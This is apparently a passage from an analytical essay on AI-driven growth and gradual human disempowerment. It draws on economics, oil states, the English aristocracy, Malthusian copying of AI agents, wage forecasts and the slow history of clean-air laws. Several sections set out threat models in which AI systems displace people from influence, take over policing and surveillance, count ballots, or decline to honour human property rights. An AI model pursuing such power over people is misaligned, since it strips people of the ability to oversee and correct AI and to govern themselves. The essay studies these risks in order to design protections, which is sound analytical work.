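Hirsch called the competition a zero-sum game, in which one person can gain only what others lose. Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly true when supply is nearly fixed. A country can create new local councils, for instance, so that more people hold office. But a country that became a thousand times as rich would be very unlikely to have a thousand times as many important offices.

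Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, uses "positional goods" only for goods such as status and power, which one person can have only if someone else has the opposite. People can share a landscape equally, but no one can command unless someone obeys. Robinson Crusoe has no power while he is alone on his island, and when Friday arrives, Crusoe can gain power only by subjecting Friday to it. If commanding counts as +1 and obeying as −1, the total is always zero. The two sides' efforts often cancel out, so people tend to put too much into competing for status and power, as countries do in an arms race.

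### A contest for influence

In a simple model of political competition, a group's influence equals its share of all groups' resources. If three groups spend 2, 3 and 5 units on lobbying over a law, their chances of getting the version they want are 20, 30 and 50 percent. If all three become ten times as rich and spend ten times as much, their chances stay the same.

Suppose people own the whole economy, which is worth 1 unit, and therefore have all the influence. The economy then grows a thousandfold, mostly through AI systems that people don't control, while people's own resources grow fivefold. People now have 5 units out of 1,000, so their share of influence has dropped from 100 percent to 0.5 percent. If the economy grew by 25 percent a year, this would take about 31 years. People's resources would grow by more than 5 percent a year, which would feel like a boom, while their share of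 influence would halve roughly every four years.

How much this matters depends on whether people can divide what they are deciding about. Half a percent of a public budget that has grown a thousandfold is five times the original budget. But a decision to go to war, or to allow machines to own land, applies to everyone. A group with half a percent of the influence will nearly always lose such a decision if the rest want something else, however rich the group is.

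### Richer people with a smaller say

Christiano worries mainly that AI will reduce people's share of influence, not their absolute wealth. He compares AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict.

Hanson cares less about the fraction. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a world of far more capable machines to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbors who obey the law and respect property, and it matters little whether those neighbors share their values. If the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, he expects people's savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a vast, rich world.

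Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that under present law, people and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would harm both. To make conflict less likely, they propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies already have, such as making contracts and owning property. These private rights don't include a vote.

A comfortable retirement would depend on law, which is a collective decision. Hanson acknowledges this in the case of immigrants, who might vote to overturn the laws under which existing residents prosper. His answer for machines depends on their using one law for everyone, which many groups in history have not done. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Machines that needed property rights to trade with each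 other would not necessarily need to extend those rights to people.

A commenter on the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that a peaceful decline in human power need not be bad, since parents also hand the world over to their children. The commenter adds that AI systems might deserve moral concern too, and that individual people could benefit from the change. Another commenter asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. The comparison with children shows that having a smaller share of power is not a harm in itself. But parents spend years raising their children and can usually expect some affection in return. With AI, people would have to secure the equivalent before they lost the influence to insist on it.

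### Why do states serve their citizens?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. States depend on their citizens mainly to work, pay taxes and fight wars.

Governments that need skilled workers and willing soldiers have a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government spends 30 units on schools and health care, and its citizens then produce enough to pay 50 more in taxes. Even a ruler who cared about nobody would spend the money. If machines did nearly all the work and the same spending raised only 2 more units in taxes, the ruler would need some other reason to spend it.

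Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's dependence on its citizens gives people more control than elections do, though elections are more visible. Dictatorships lack fair elections but still need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders or let an uprising succeed. AI could remove this check by taking over surveillance and fighting. It could also draft laws and advise the politicians who pass them, leaving citizens with votes that decide less and less. A government that resisted these changes might fall behind its rivals.

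Redistribution doesn't solve the problem in this account. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend more than ever on a government that no longer depended on them. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that such payments could also set people against each other. If the total is fixed, every group has a reason to argue that others deserve less. He conceded that people might instead unite to demand a larger total.

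Wiblin objected that people without jobs would have more time for politics than ever, and AI to help them, so they should become more powerful. Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict protest for exactly this reason, and could do so once they no longer needed people to move around freely and go to work. His reply is convincing for a government that already has machines to police its citizens, but weaker for the years before that, when millions of newly unemployed voters could still remove a government that threatened their rights.

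### The evidence from oil

States funded by oil are the closest existing test of this argument, because they can operate without taxing citizens much. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of *rentier states*, which rely on income from resources and can use it to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He also found some evidence that low taxes and generous public spending reduced the demand for democracy, and that oil money paid for stronger security forces.

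Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that oil makes countries less democratic. They followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800, because countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many ways unrelated to oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, but many governments went on to nationalize the industry and collect the money themselves.

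If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage comes from governments collecting wealth without needing their citizens, which fits the account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But most of the evidence concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic, so it is weaker evidence about democracies that become rich in resources. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Venezuela had been a democracy for about four decades before its government began to dismantle that democracy, though oil was far from the only cause.

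*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens became much richer without gaining much say in how their countries are run.

Evidence from oil states also tests only part of the argument. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs citizens to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. A state that could replace all of them would be less constrained than any oil state has been, and no country provides evidence about such a state.

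### The English aristocracy

Both sides of the debate cite the English aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and power. Peers sat in the House of Lords, where they could block bills from the elected House of Commons. They also effectively chose hundreds of the Commons' members, according to the New York Review of Books. Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy* reports that a few thousand families owned over half of Britain's farmland around 1850.

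*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* treats the aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the capital and controlled the political system, but lost their dominant position within one or two centuries. Duvenaud makes the same comparison and believes the aristocrats also became a little poorer in absolute terms.

The records of what peers left when they died don't support that last point. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that peers' wealth held up through the farming depression of the late nineteenth century and fell seriously only from the Second World War. It began to recover in the 1980s and eventually returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, though not relative to the rest of the country's wealth. The average peer inherited enough never to have to work. These figures leave out family trusts, so they probably understate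 how rich the peers remained.

The order of events is more troubling than the final result, because the peers lost the power to stop inheritance taxes a generation before their largest losses of wealth. First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay* summarizes the historian David Cannadine's view that the aristocracy had as much power as ever in the 1870s. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws and kept only a power to delay them. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1920 and 80 percent by 1950. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes the peers' losses mainly to the political and fiscal climate after the war and finds little sign that they managed their money worse than newer rich families. A group whose share of influence falls may therefore lose absolute wealth as well, even in a growing country that respects the law.

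The last hereditary peers lost their right to sit in the House of Lords on April 29, 2026. The House of Lords Library counted 85 of them in March, and the government gave 29 of them seats for life, partly because the opposition relied on their experience. They lost power about as gently as a group can, but they are a selective example, since aristocrats fared far worse in the French and Russian revolutions.

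The people who displaced the English aristocracy had much in common with it. Rich businessmen accepted titles, bought country houses and sent their children to the same schools as aristocrats. They also needed the same air and food, so a country that suited them was livable for aristocrats too. If AI systems displace humans, humans can't count on sharing customs or needs with them.

### Votes and vetoes

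The contest model assumes that people's influence is proportional to their resources, but the decline of the aristocracy shows that this isn't always true. Most of the voters who outnumbered the peers owned very little. A billionaire and a cleaner each have one vote in an election, though the billionaire can also pay for advertisements.

Suppose votes, which only people have, determine a fraction v of the outcome, and resources determine the rest. If people own a fraction s of the resources, their influence is

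v + (1 − v)s.

If s is 0.5 percent, people have about 10 percent of the influence when votes count for a tenth of the outcome, and about 50 percent when they count for half. Further growth of the AI economy can shrink only the second term. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this kind of protection when it answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

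Retired people are good evidence that votes can protect those whose work nobody needs. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet pensions and health care for the elderly are among the largest expenses of most rich democracies. This is hard to explain with Kulveit and colleagues' account. Part of the explanation is that workers expect to grow old and want their parents looked after, and AI systems would have no such reason to support retired humans. But the votes of the elderly surely help too.

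A veto can be worth even more than a vote. France and Britain each produce only about 3 percent of the world's output, but either can block a United Nations Security Council resolution as easily as the United States can. A veto suits a group that mainly wants to keep what it has, such as Hanson's retirees. But it can't make others do anything new, so people would need more than a veto to correct a harmful objective that AI systems were already pursuing.

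People can also bargain with something that others need. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate jointly over the use of their work in AI systems. A whole profession that refuses might affect an AI company in a way that a single writer cannot. Like a strike, this works only while the company needs what they produce.

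All these protections are vulnerable because people with enough resources can try to change the rules. In the formula, money spent on persuading voters or weakening parliaments reduces v. The House of Lords gave up its veto in 1911 because the government threatened to appoint enough new peers to outvote the old ones. Rules last while their enforcers are willing to uphold them, and so far those enforcers have always been human officials, judges and soldiers. A constitution that gave humans every vote would protect them much less if AI systems counted the ballots and commanded the police.

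### Control over one's own life

Influence over other people has a fixed total, but control over one's own life doesn't, because one person's freedom to choose a job, a religion or a spouse doesn't reduce anyone else's. In Pagano's terms, the pluses of commanding and the minuses of being commanded add up to zero both in a society full of masters and servants and in one where nobody commands anybody. Growth can help a society move from the first kind to the second, because a servant with a year's savings can leave a cruel employer and a woman with her own income can leave a bad marriage.

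Someone who cares mostly about this kind of freedom could accept a much smaller share of political influence. With five times the income, they might have more control over how they spent each day than they had when people ran everything. Those who want to help decide humanity's future would still have lost influence that money can't replace.

But even private freedom depends on collective decisions, because others have to agree to respect it. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land after machines have taken over the economy. The land and energy they use could run perhaps millions of AI minds, and the machines or the government might come to regard the family as selfish. In a less deliberate version described by Kulveit and colleagues, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

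To prevent this, the family needs a right to its home that others can't remove without its consent, and a reliable way to enforce that right. It doesn't need a large share of influence. But others give up more by respecting the right as they find more valuable uses for the land, so growth can make the home less secure even while it makes the family richer.

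## Who keeps the gains if AI agents can be copied at will?

Land grows more valuable in an AI economy partly because nobody can make more of it. But once a company has trained an AI agent, it can start another as soon as it has a free computer, without the years it takes to raise and educate a human worker. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus described an economy in which the number of workers can grow but the amount of land is fixed. He argued that better farming would lead to more workers instead of richer ones. If the same holds for agents that can multiply within months, growth could leave each agent with no more than before, and people's gains would depend on what they own.

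### The Malthusian result

Suppose output, Y, depends on technology, A, the number of agents, N, and a fixed amount of land, T:

Y = A × N¹⁻ᵃ × Tᵃ.

In a competitive market, a is the share of output that goes to landowners, and the agents earn the rest. Dividing by N gives output per agent, A × (T/N)ᵃ. Because T never changes,

growth in income per agent = technical progress − a × population growth.

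If a is 0.2 and technology stands still, doubling the number of agents raises total output by 74 percent and lowers output per agent by 13 percent, because each agent has half as much land to work with. With technical progress of 10 percent a year, a population growing by 50 percent a year absorbs the whole gain. Total output and land rents both grow by 50 percent a year, while the income of each agent stays the same. (These are continuous rates, so 50 percent a year means doubling about every 17 months.)

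Copying tends to push the population toward the growth rate that keeps incomes equal to the cost of running an agent, though nothing forces it to match that rate exactly. If the population grows more slowly, incomes rise above that cost, so more copies become worthwhile. If it grows faster, incomes fall below the cost, and some copies have to shut down. Faster progress therefore supports a faster-growing population, with no lasting gain for its members.

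The result depends on a, the fixed factor's share of income. If a were zero, twice as many agents would produce twice as much, and income per agent would rise with technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the present share of natural resources below 5 percent. At a 5 percent share, the population would have to double every four months to offset technological progress of 10 percent a year. The stock of computing power from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has doubled about every ten months. If the number of agents grew at that pace, the growth would offset about 4 percentage points of annual progress at a share of 5 percent, and about 17 points at a share of 20 percent. So the Malthusian result is not imminent, but the share could rise. Trammell and Korinek find that if production needs some resource that machines can't replace, the owners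 of that resource eventually receive nearly all income.

### How people escaped

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) divides economic history by which input was scarce. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce, and people multiplied until they earned just enough to survive. After the industrial revolution, labor was scarce, because factories and machines multiplied faster than people did. Output in advanced countries grew about 20-fold, and wages rose with it.

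The formula shows why slow births mattered. If landowners received 30 percent of income, population growth of a third of a percent a year would cancel the gains from technological progress of 0.1 percent a year, and farming societies could grow that fast. Cancelling progress of 1.5 percent a year would take population growth of 5 percent, which is faster than people can have children. At first, technology improved too fast for births to keep up. Then families became smaller, even though parents could afford more children than ever. British women had about five children each in the middle of the nineteenth century and about two by the 1930s.

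Evolution could in principle undo this, because groups that want large families make up a larger share of each new generation. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, mentions the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. But he thinks this process is too slow to catch up with a modern economy. A human generation takes more than twenty years, and an economy growing by 4 percent a year more than doubles in that time.

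### Why copies might not escape

Hanson was writing about *uploads*, computer models of particular human brains that behave like the originals. He imagines an upload who earns well as a contract lawyer, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living, even if it had to start by repaying a loan for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. The outcome would be the same even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones would fill the profession and the others would have to match their wages or leave.

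In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said this wage would cover the hardware's rent and running costs, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $100,000 and a million copies share the bill, each has to earn back only ten cents. The wage could then be far below what a human needs to live on.

Today, companies rather than the AI agents themselves decide how many copies to run, and a company will run one more whenever customers pay more for the copy's work than the computer costs. If many companies can offer similar agents, competition brings the price of the work down to about that cost. A company with a much better agent than its rivals can charge more for as long as its lead lasts.

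Hanson later modeled this process numerically in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, computers at first only assist workers, and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Computer prices halve every two years, and at some point it becomes cheaper to build a machine than to hire a person for any job. Growth then jumps to 45 percent a year. But the number of machine workers grows by about 80 percent a year, so output per worker, human or machine, falls by half every two years. Hanson notes that the average human could still get richer quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital.

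### Competition that leaves room for nothing else

Low wages also affect what agents can be like. Hanson expects selection to favor uploads who get the best long-term return from each copy, and to eliminate "frills" that don't add to productivity. Uploads would still rest if it made them work better, but they probably wouldn't have hobbies or children.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization while everything people care about gradually disappears. Humor, play and perhaps even consciousness would last only while agents that had them competed as well as agents that didn't.

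Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, generalized the argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He argues that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who refuse tend to disappear. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. Some then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and they outbreed the rest. In the end the art is gone and the rats are as hungry as before. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races and in companies that cut corners because their competitors do.

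Competition in these stories has the same effect as the optimizer in Theorem 1, even though no one designed a proxy. It favors agents that can pay for more copies, so anything that uses resources without helping them do so falls to its floor. A larger budget helps only briefly, because the population grows until it has used up the extra resources. This is a more serious problem for the growth objection than a single badly designed optimizer, because someone might correct that optimizer's objective.

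Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have held the process back so far, and that technology weakens the first three. For AI agents, the need to please customers deserves more weight than he gives it. Companies copy the agents that people pay for, so an agent's sense of humor will survive if customers enjoy it. That protection is weaker where agents work mainly for other agents, which may not value humor.

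The copies' poverty does not trouble Hanson, because an upload who makes many copies presumably prefers many poorer successors to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But selection also shapes that preference. If only agents who don't mind hardship get copied, their contentment is little evidence of whether earlier generations would have wanted this future.

### Contests that consume the prize

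Agents can also lose their gains by competing for something that already exists. The economist Gordon Tullock analyzed such contests in 1980. Suppose n identical lobbyists compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in the contest for influence. Each lobbyist keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, so in equilibrium each spends V(n − 1)/n².

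Two contestants for a contract worth $100 million spend $25 million each, or half the prize between them. Ten contestants spend $90 million in total, and a hundred spend $99 million. Economists call this *rent dissipation*. If growth makes the prize ten times as large, n contestants spend ten times as much and together still keep 1/n of the prize.

Cheap copies can make this worse by bringing in more contestants, depending on who controls them. A thousand agents that work for one company count as one contestant, because the company has no reason to outbid itself. The effect also depends on where the spending goes. If a government auctions a radio frequency, the winning bid goes to the public. If it gives the frequency to whoever argues best for it, the same money goes to computing time that agents use up writing arguments.

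### What happens to wages?

People compete with AI agents for work, so if the agents earn less, human wages could fall too. Recent economic models differ on how far wages would fall, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about what stays scarce.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant takes computers that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods a year, no firm will pay the accountant more than that, even after the economy has grown a thousandfold. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as live performance, but only where their wages stay below the cost of automating the work. Because the economy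 keeps growing while the limit on wages stays fixed, the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

Yet in the same model, total wages don't fall below their pre-AI level. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there, a competitive economy would already have moved them there. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, its residents have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that total could rise while wages fall, leaving people who own no land worse off.

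Trammell and Korinek compare the cases directly. The table shows what happens to long-run wages if machines can do the work and most new technology makes machines more productive.

| How well machines replace people | No fixed factor | A fixed factor such as land |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |
| Well but not perfectly | Wages rise faster and faster | Wages may rise or fall |

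The labor share falls towards zero in all four cases. Wages can still rise in some of them because a tiny share of an enormous output may be a lot of money. When land is fixed and machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise only if a measure of substitutability is below the share of income that doesn't go to land. The measure is 1 for perfect substitutes. With a land share of 5 percent, it has to be below 0.95, so people would need to differ from machines only slightly for their wages to rise. With a land share of 20 percent, it would have to be below 0.8.

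Output grows quickly even though land is fixed. In the long run its growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of income, so progress of 1 percent a year and a land share of 5 percent give growth of 20 percent a year. This is the Malthusian formula again, with machines in place of people. The economy adds machines until the return on one more is no higher than before.

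Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds as well as how far it goes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a race between automation, which makes workers easier to replace, and new capital, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation continues at its traditional pace and some tasks always need people, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, arrives within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before then, while output growth reaches 18 percent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but they start to recover around the ninth year because many tasks still need people.

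The first scenario no longer ends well for workers once a fixed factor is added. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10 percent share of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. The minerals limit how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation.

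Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make the nearest-term forecasts in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the research institute of the AI company Anthropic published in September. They model the US economy to 2030 under three scenarios for how much office and professional work AI takes over, but don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
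| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in office and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total labor income is almost unchanged, so owners of capital receive essentially the whole gain. The average wage is higher, but 11.9 percent of workers are unemployed. Someone who would have earned $60,000 from investments gets about $109,000 if their returns are average, while an office worker who would have earned the same amount gets about $53,000 if they still have a job.

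These results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can build more capital. If capital is much harder to expand than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at the usual return, it is 30.1 percent higher. Chips and power plants that take years to build therefore act like a fixed factor for a while. Wages in other jobs rise by a third in the extreme scenario partly because the model leaves out advances in robotics, so electricians and builders might not keep that advantage for long.

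### Does the surplus go to human owners?

Falling wages don't have to make people poor. Tom Davidson, who cowrote the survey of principal-agent models, argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. If AI systems do earn wages, copying will probably drive those wages down to the cost of running them, so the surplus still goes to the owners. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

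On this view, the Malthusian result benefits people. In the example with a land share of 0.2, the agents earn their running costs forever, while rents grow by 50 percent a year. If people own the land and their number grows slowly, each person gets richer at nearly that rate. Hanson similarly expects humans to stay well above subsistence, while the machines, which would vastly outnumber them, would earn only enough to keep running. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this view with him and reports in *What the Future Holds* that they agreed almost completely.

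The argument is a sound reply to the claim that cheap AI labor must impoverish humanity as a whole, but it depends on people continuing to own the assets that stay scarce.

AI systems might come to own capital. Davidson doesn't see why competition would bring this about, since an owner can let an AI manage a fortune without giving it any of the money. But they could own capital if they had the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, and a small difference in saving would then compound. Suppose people own 99 percent of all wealth and spend enough of their returns that their wealth grows by 15 percent a year, while the AI systems' 1 percent grows by 19 percent. After a century the AI systems own about 36 percent. People are vastly richer in everything that machines can make, but they face serious competition from AI systems for every piece of land. Davidson also sketches a less formal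 version, in which people get used to letting AI systems spend part of the economy's output on aims that nobody else values.

Ownership also has to be secure, and the English aristocracy's was not once it had lost its political power. Hanson considers whether uploads might seize other people's property. He compares this to short people plotting to kill tall people, which would leave people wondering which group would be next. He thinks violence is less likely between groups that live and trade together than between groups kept apart, so he advises against segregating uploads or treating them as property. That advice is in tension with Davidson's argument, which is strongest when AI systems are property and earn nothing.

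The most immediate difficulty is unequal ownership. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humans own capital that brings in significant income. He expects economic power to become far more concentrated, although he doesn't expect all humans to lose it. Much of the world's population owns little besides its ability to work. For these people, it makes little difference whether the gains go to machines or to a few thousand shareholders, unless the shareholders are easier to tax than machines.

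How much owners gain depends on the kind of capital they own. Korinek separates things that machines can reproduce, such as chips and robots, from things they can't, such as land and some raw materials. New factories eventually lower the return on chips, so the lasting surplus goes to owners of things that can't be copied. The law creates some of this scarcity, because a patent restricts an idea that everyone could otherwise use for free.

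Korinek also warns that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers and robots, much as nursing care does when phones become cheaper to make. A tenant can then become poorer while the average person becomes much richer. Suppose a tenant has an income of 100 and pays 30 in rent, both measured in machine-made goods. If the income doubles and the rent rises fivefold, the tenant has 50 left for everything else instead of 70.

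Being human is the one asset people have that nobody can copy. Korinek expects some customers to go on wanting human therapists, childminders, athletes, and priests. In Hanson's growth model, if this kind of work keeps 5 percent of all income, wages rise along with output per person, and the economy still doubles every 27 months. But such demand depends on taste, and Korinek thinks it may decline as choosing a human means giving up more and more quality.

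### What would keep the gains from disappearing?

Governments could limit copying. If the population of agents in the example is allowed to grow by only 20 percent a year instead of 50, income per agent rises by 6 percent a year, and the agents or their owners have something left over. If governments sell permission to copy to the highest bidder, agents that spend nothing on frills can bid the most, so the pressure on everything unproductive continues, although the public collects the money. Allocating permission by lottery would weaken that pressure.

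Hanson prefers a tax on copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He points out that if wealth is counted per copy, the policy would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

Taxing land or other fixed factors doesn't reduce their supply, whereas taxing chips discourages companies from making them. A tax on fixed factors wouldn't raise the agents' incomes or slow their copying, but it would spread the surplus among people who own nothing. However, it might not raise enough money. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping office and professional workers' total income at what it would be without AI would take about 9 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario. If natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, taxing all of those earnings would not be enough.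 If they came to earn 20 percent, a 45 percent tax on those earnings would cover the cost.

Ownership rules could spread the gains before any tax is due. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Clear ownership also prevents some contests, because nobody needs to race for a fishing ground or an orbit that already belongs to someone. But unless the rules forbid it, people can sell their shares, and after a generation the holdings might be as unequal as before.

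All these measures are easier for countries to adopt together than alone. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agents succeed. Davidson is fairly optimistic about coordination in general, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and trustworthy AI advisers could warn them of what they stand to lose. But countries would be strongly tempted to leave such an agreement. In the example, a country that limits copying to 20 percent a year grows by 26 percent, and one that allows 50 percent grows by 50 percent. If they start out equal, the second economy is 11 times as large after ten years.

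## Can institutions that protect unpriced goods keep up with AI-speed growth?

Limits on copying and taxes on land would take years to negotiate and pass, and an AI economy could change a great deal in that time. Any rule that protects an unpriced good has the same problem. These rules correct a proxy, such as profit, from outside. A fine for dark smoke, for example, gives a factory owner who cares only about profit a reason to keep the air clean. People have corrected many proxies this way, but usually long after the damage began.

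### The speed limit on corrections

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when repeated correction is sure to help. In this version of their model, people inspect the world at regular intervals, then either switch the optimizer off or give it a new proxy. The proxy can count only some attributes, so people choose those that currently add the most utility per unit of budget. Near the current state, any increase in such a proxy also increases true utility. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the optimizer can't leave this region before the next inspection. If the optimizer changes the world at a speed below ε and people inspect the world every δ units of time, the region has to extend at least εδ in every direction. To keep this guarantee when the optimizer moves ten times as fast, people have to inspect the world ten times as often.

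The content site shows what happens at different speeds. It starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. At first, spending an extra unit of budget on revenue adds twice as much utility as spending it on diversity, so a proxy that counts revenue and engagement quality is a good choice until all four attributes reach 5.

Suppose people inspect the site once a week. If the optimizer raises revenue and engagement quality by 0.1 a day, those attributes reach 5 after 20 days. At the third inspection, a day later, true utility is still very close to its maximum of 20, and people can switch the optimizer off. At 1 a day, the optimizer reaches the corner in about four days, and by the first inspection true utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

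The guarantee also requires that the optimizer not waste resources, so it may reduce diversity only to free resources for the attributes it counts. If it could destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also know which attributes currently matter most, including unmeasured ones, and the optimizer must not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy. Exceeding the speed limit removes the guarantee but doesn't make harm certain.

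### What a delay costs

Suppose people take 20 years to remedy a harm after its first sign. In that time, an economy that grows continuously at 3 percent a year becomes 1.8 times as large, and one that grows at 30 percent a year becomes about 400 times as large. At the faster rate, people would have to remedy the harm within two years to limit the economy's growth in the meantime to 1.8 times.

The difference is smaller, though still large, for pollutants that build up. If emissions grow in step with output, the total over those 20 years is 27 times the initial annual amount at 3 percent growth and about 1,340 times at 30 percent. But emissions can grow more slowly than output, since a boom in software, for example, might add very little pollution.

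### How long did protective laws take?

London had laws against smoke for a century before it had one that worked. Farran, in *The Great London Smog of 1952*, describes acts of 1853 and 1856 that covered factories, public baths and steamboats on the Thames but exempted private homes, which produced much of the smoke. Later, smoke had to be "black" to break the law, which was hard to prove, so few cases reached court. As early as 1880, the meteorologist Rollo Russell published a pamphlet blaming many deaths each year on smoky fogs. Hanlon (2024), in *London Fog*, estimates that pollution during fogs caused at least one in every 200 deaths in the city between 1866 and 1965.

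In December 1952 a five-day smog in London raised weekly deaths from 945 to 2,484. Estimates of the total deaths it caused range from about 4,000 to 12,000. Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for housing, proposed a committee and wrote to colleagues, "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy". The committee found that household fires were the largest source of smoke, and that air pollution caused about £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness and death. A member of Parliament then introduced a bill based on the committee's findings, but withdrew it when the government promised a somewhat weaker bill.

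That bill became the Clean Air Act of 1956. It let local authorities restrict coal fires, and public funds paid 70 percent of the cost of converting a fireplace. But factories could claim up to seven years' grace, and by late 1959 only 104 smoke control orders were in operation in England and Wales. Another fog killed about 750 Londoners in 1962.

Governments acted faster on the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. DuPont, which made CFCs, dismissed this as "a science fiction tale", according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Happy UN Ozone Day* (2017). The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, but the first treaty, which 28 countries signed in 1985, committed them only to monitoring, according to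 Manila Bulletin's *Ozone layer how the hole was plugged* (2023). Later that year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs, dates from 1987 (United Nations Environment Programme, *Ozone Timeline*). It took effect in 1989, and all its members had phased out CFCs by 2010. The ozone layer should return to its pre-1980 condition around the middle of this century. NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, reported in November that weather had worsened this year's ozone losses but that the recovery was still on track.

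No comparable rule covers carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Annual emissions from fossil fuels nearly doubled between 1979 and 2024.

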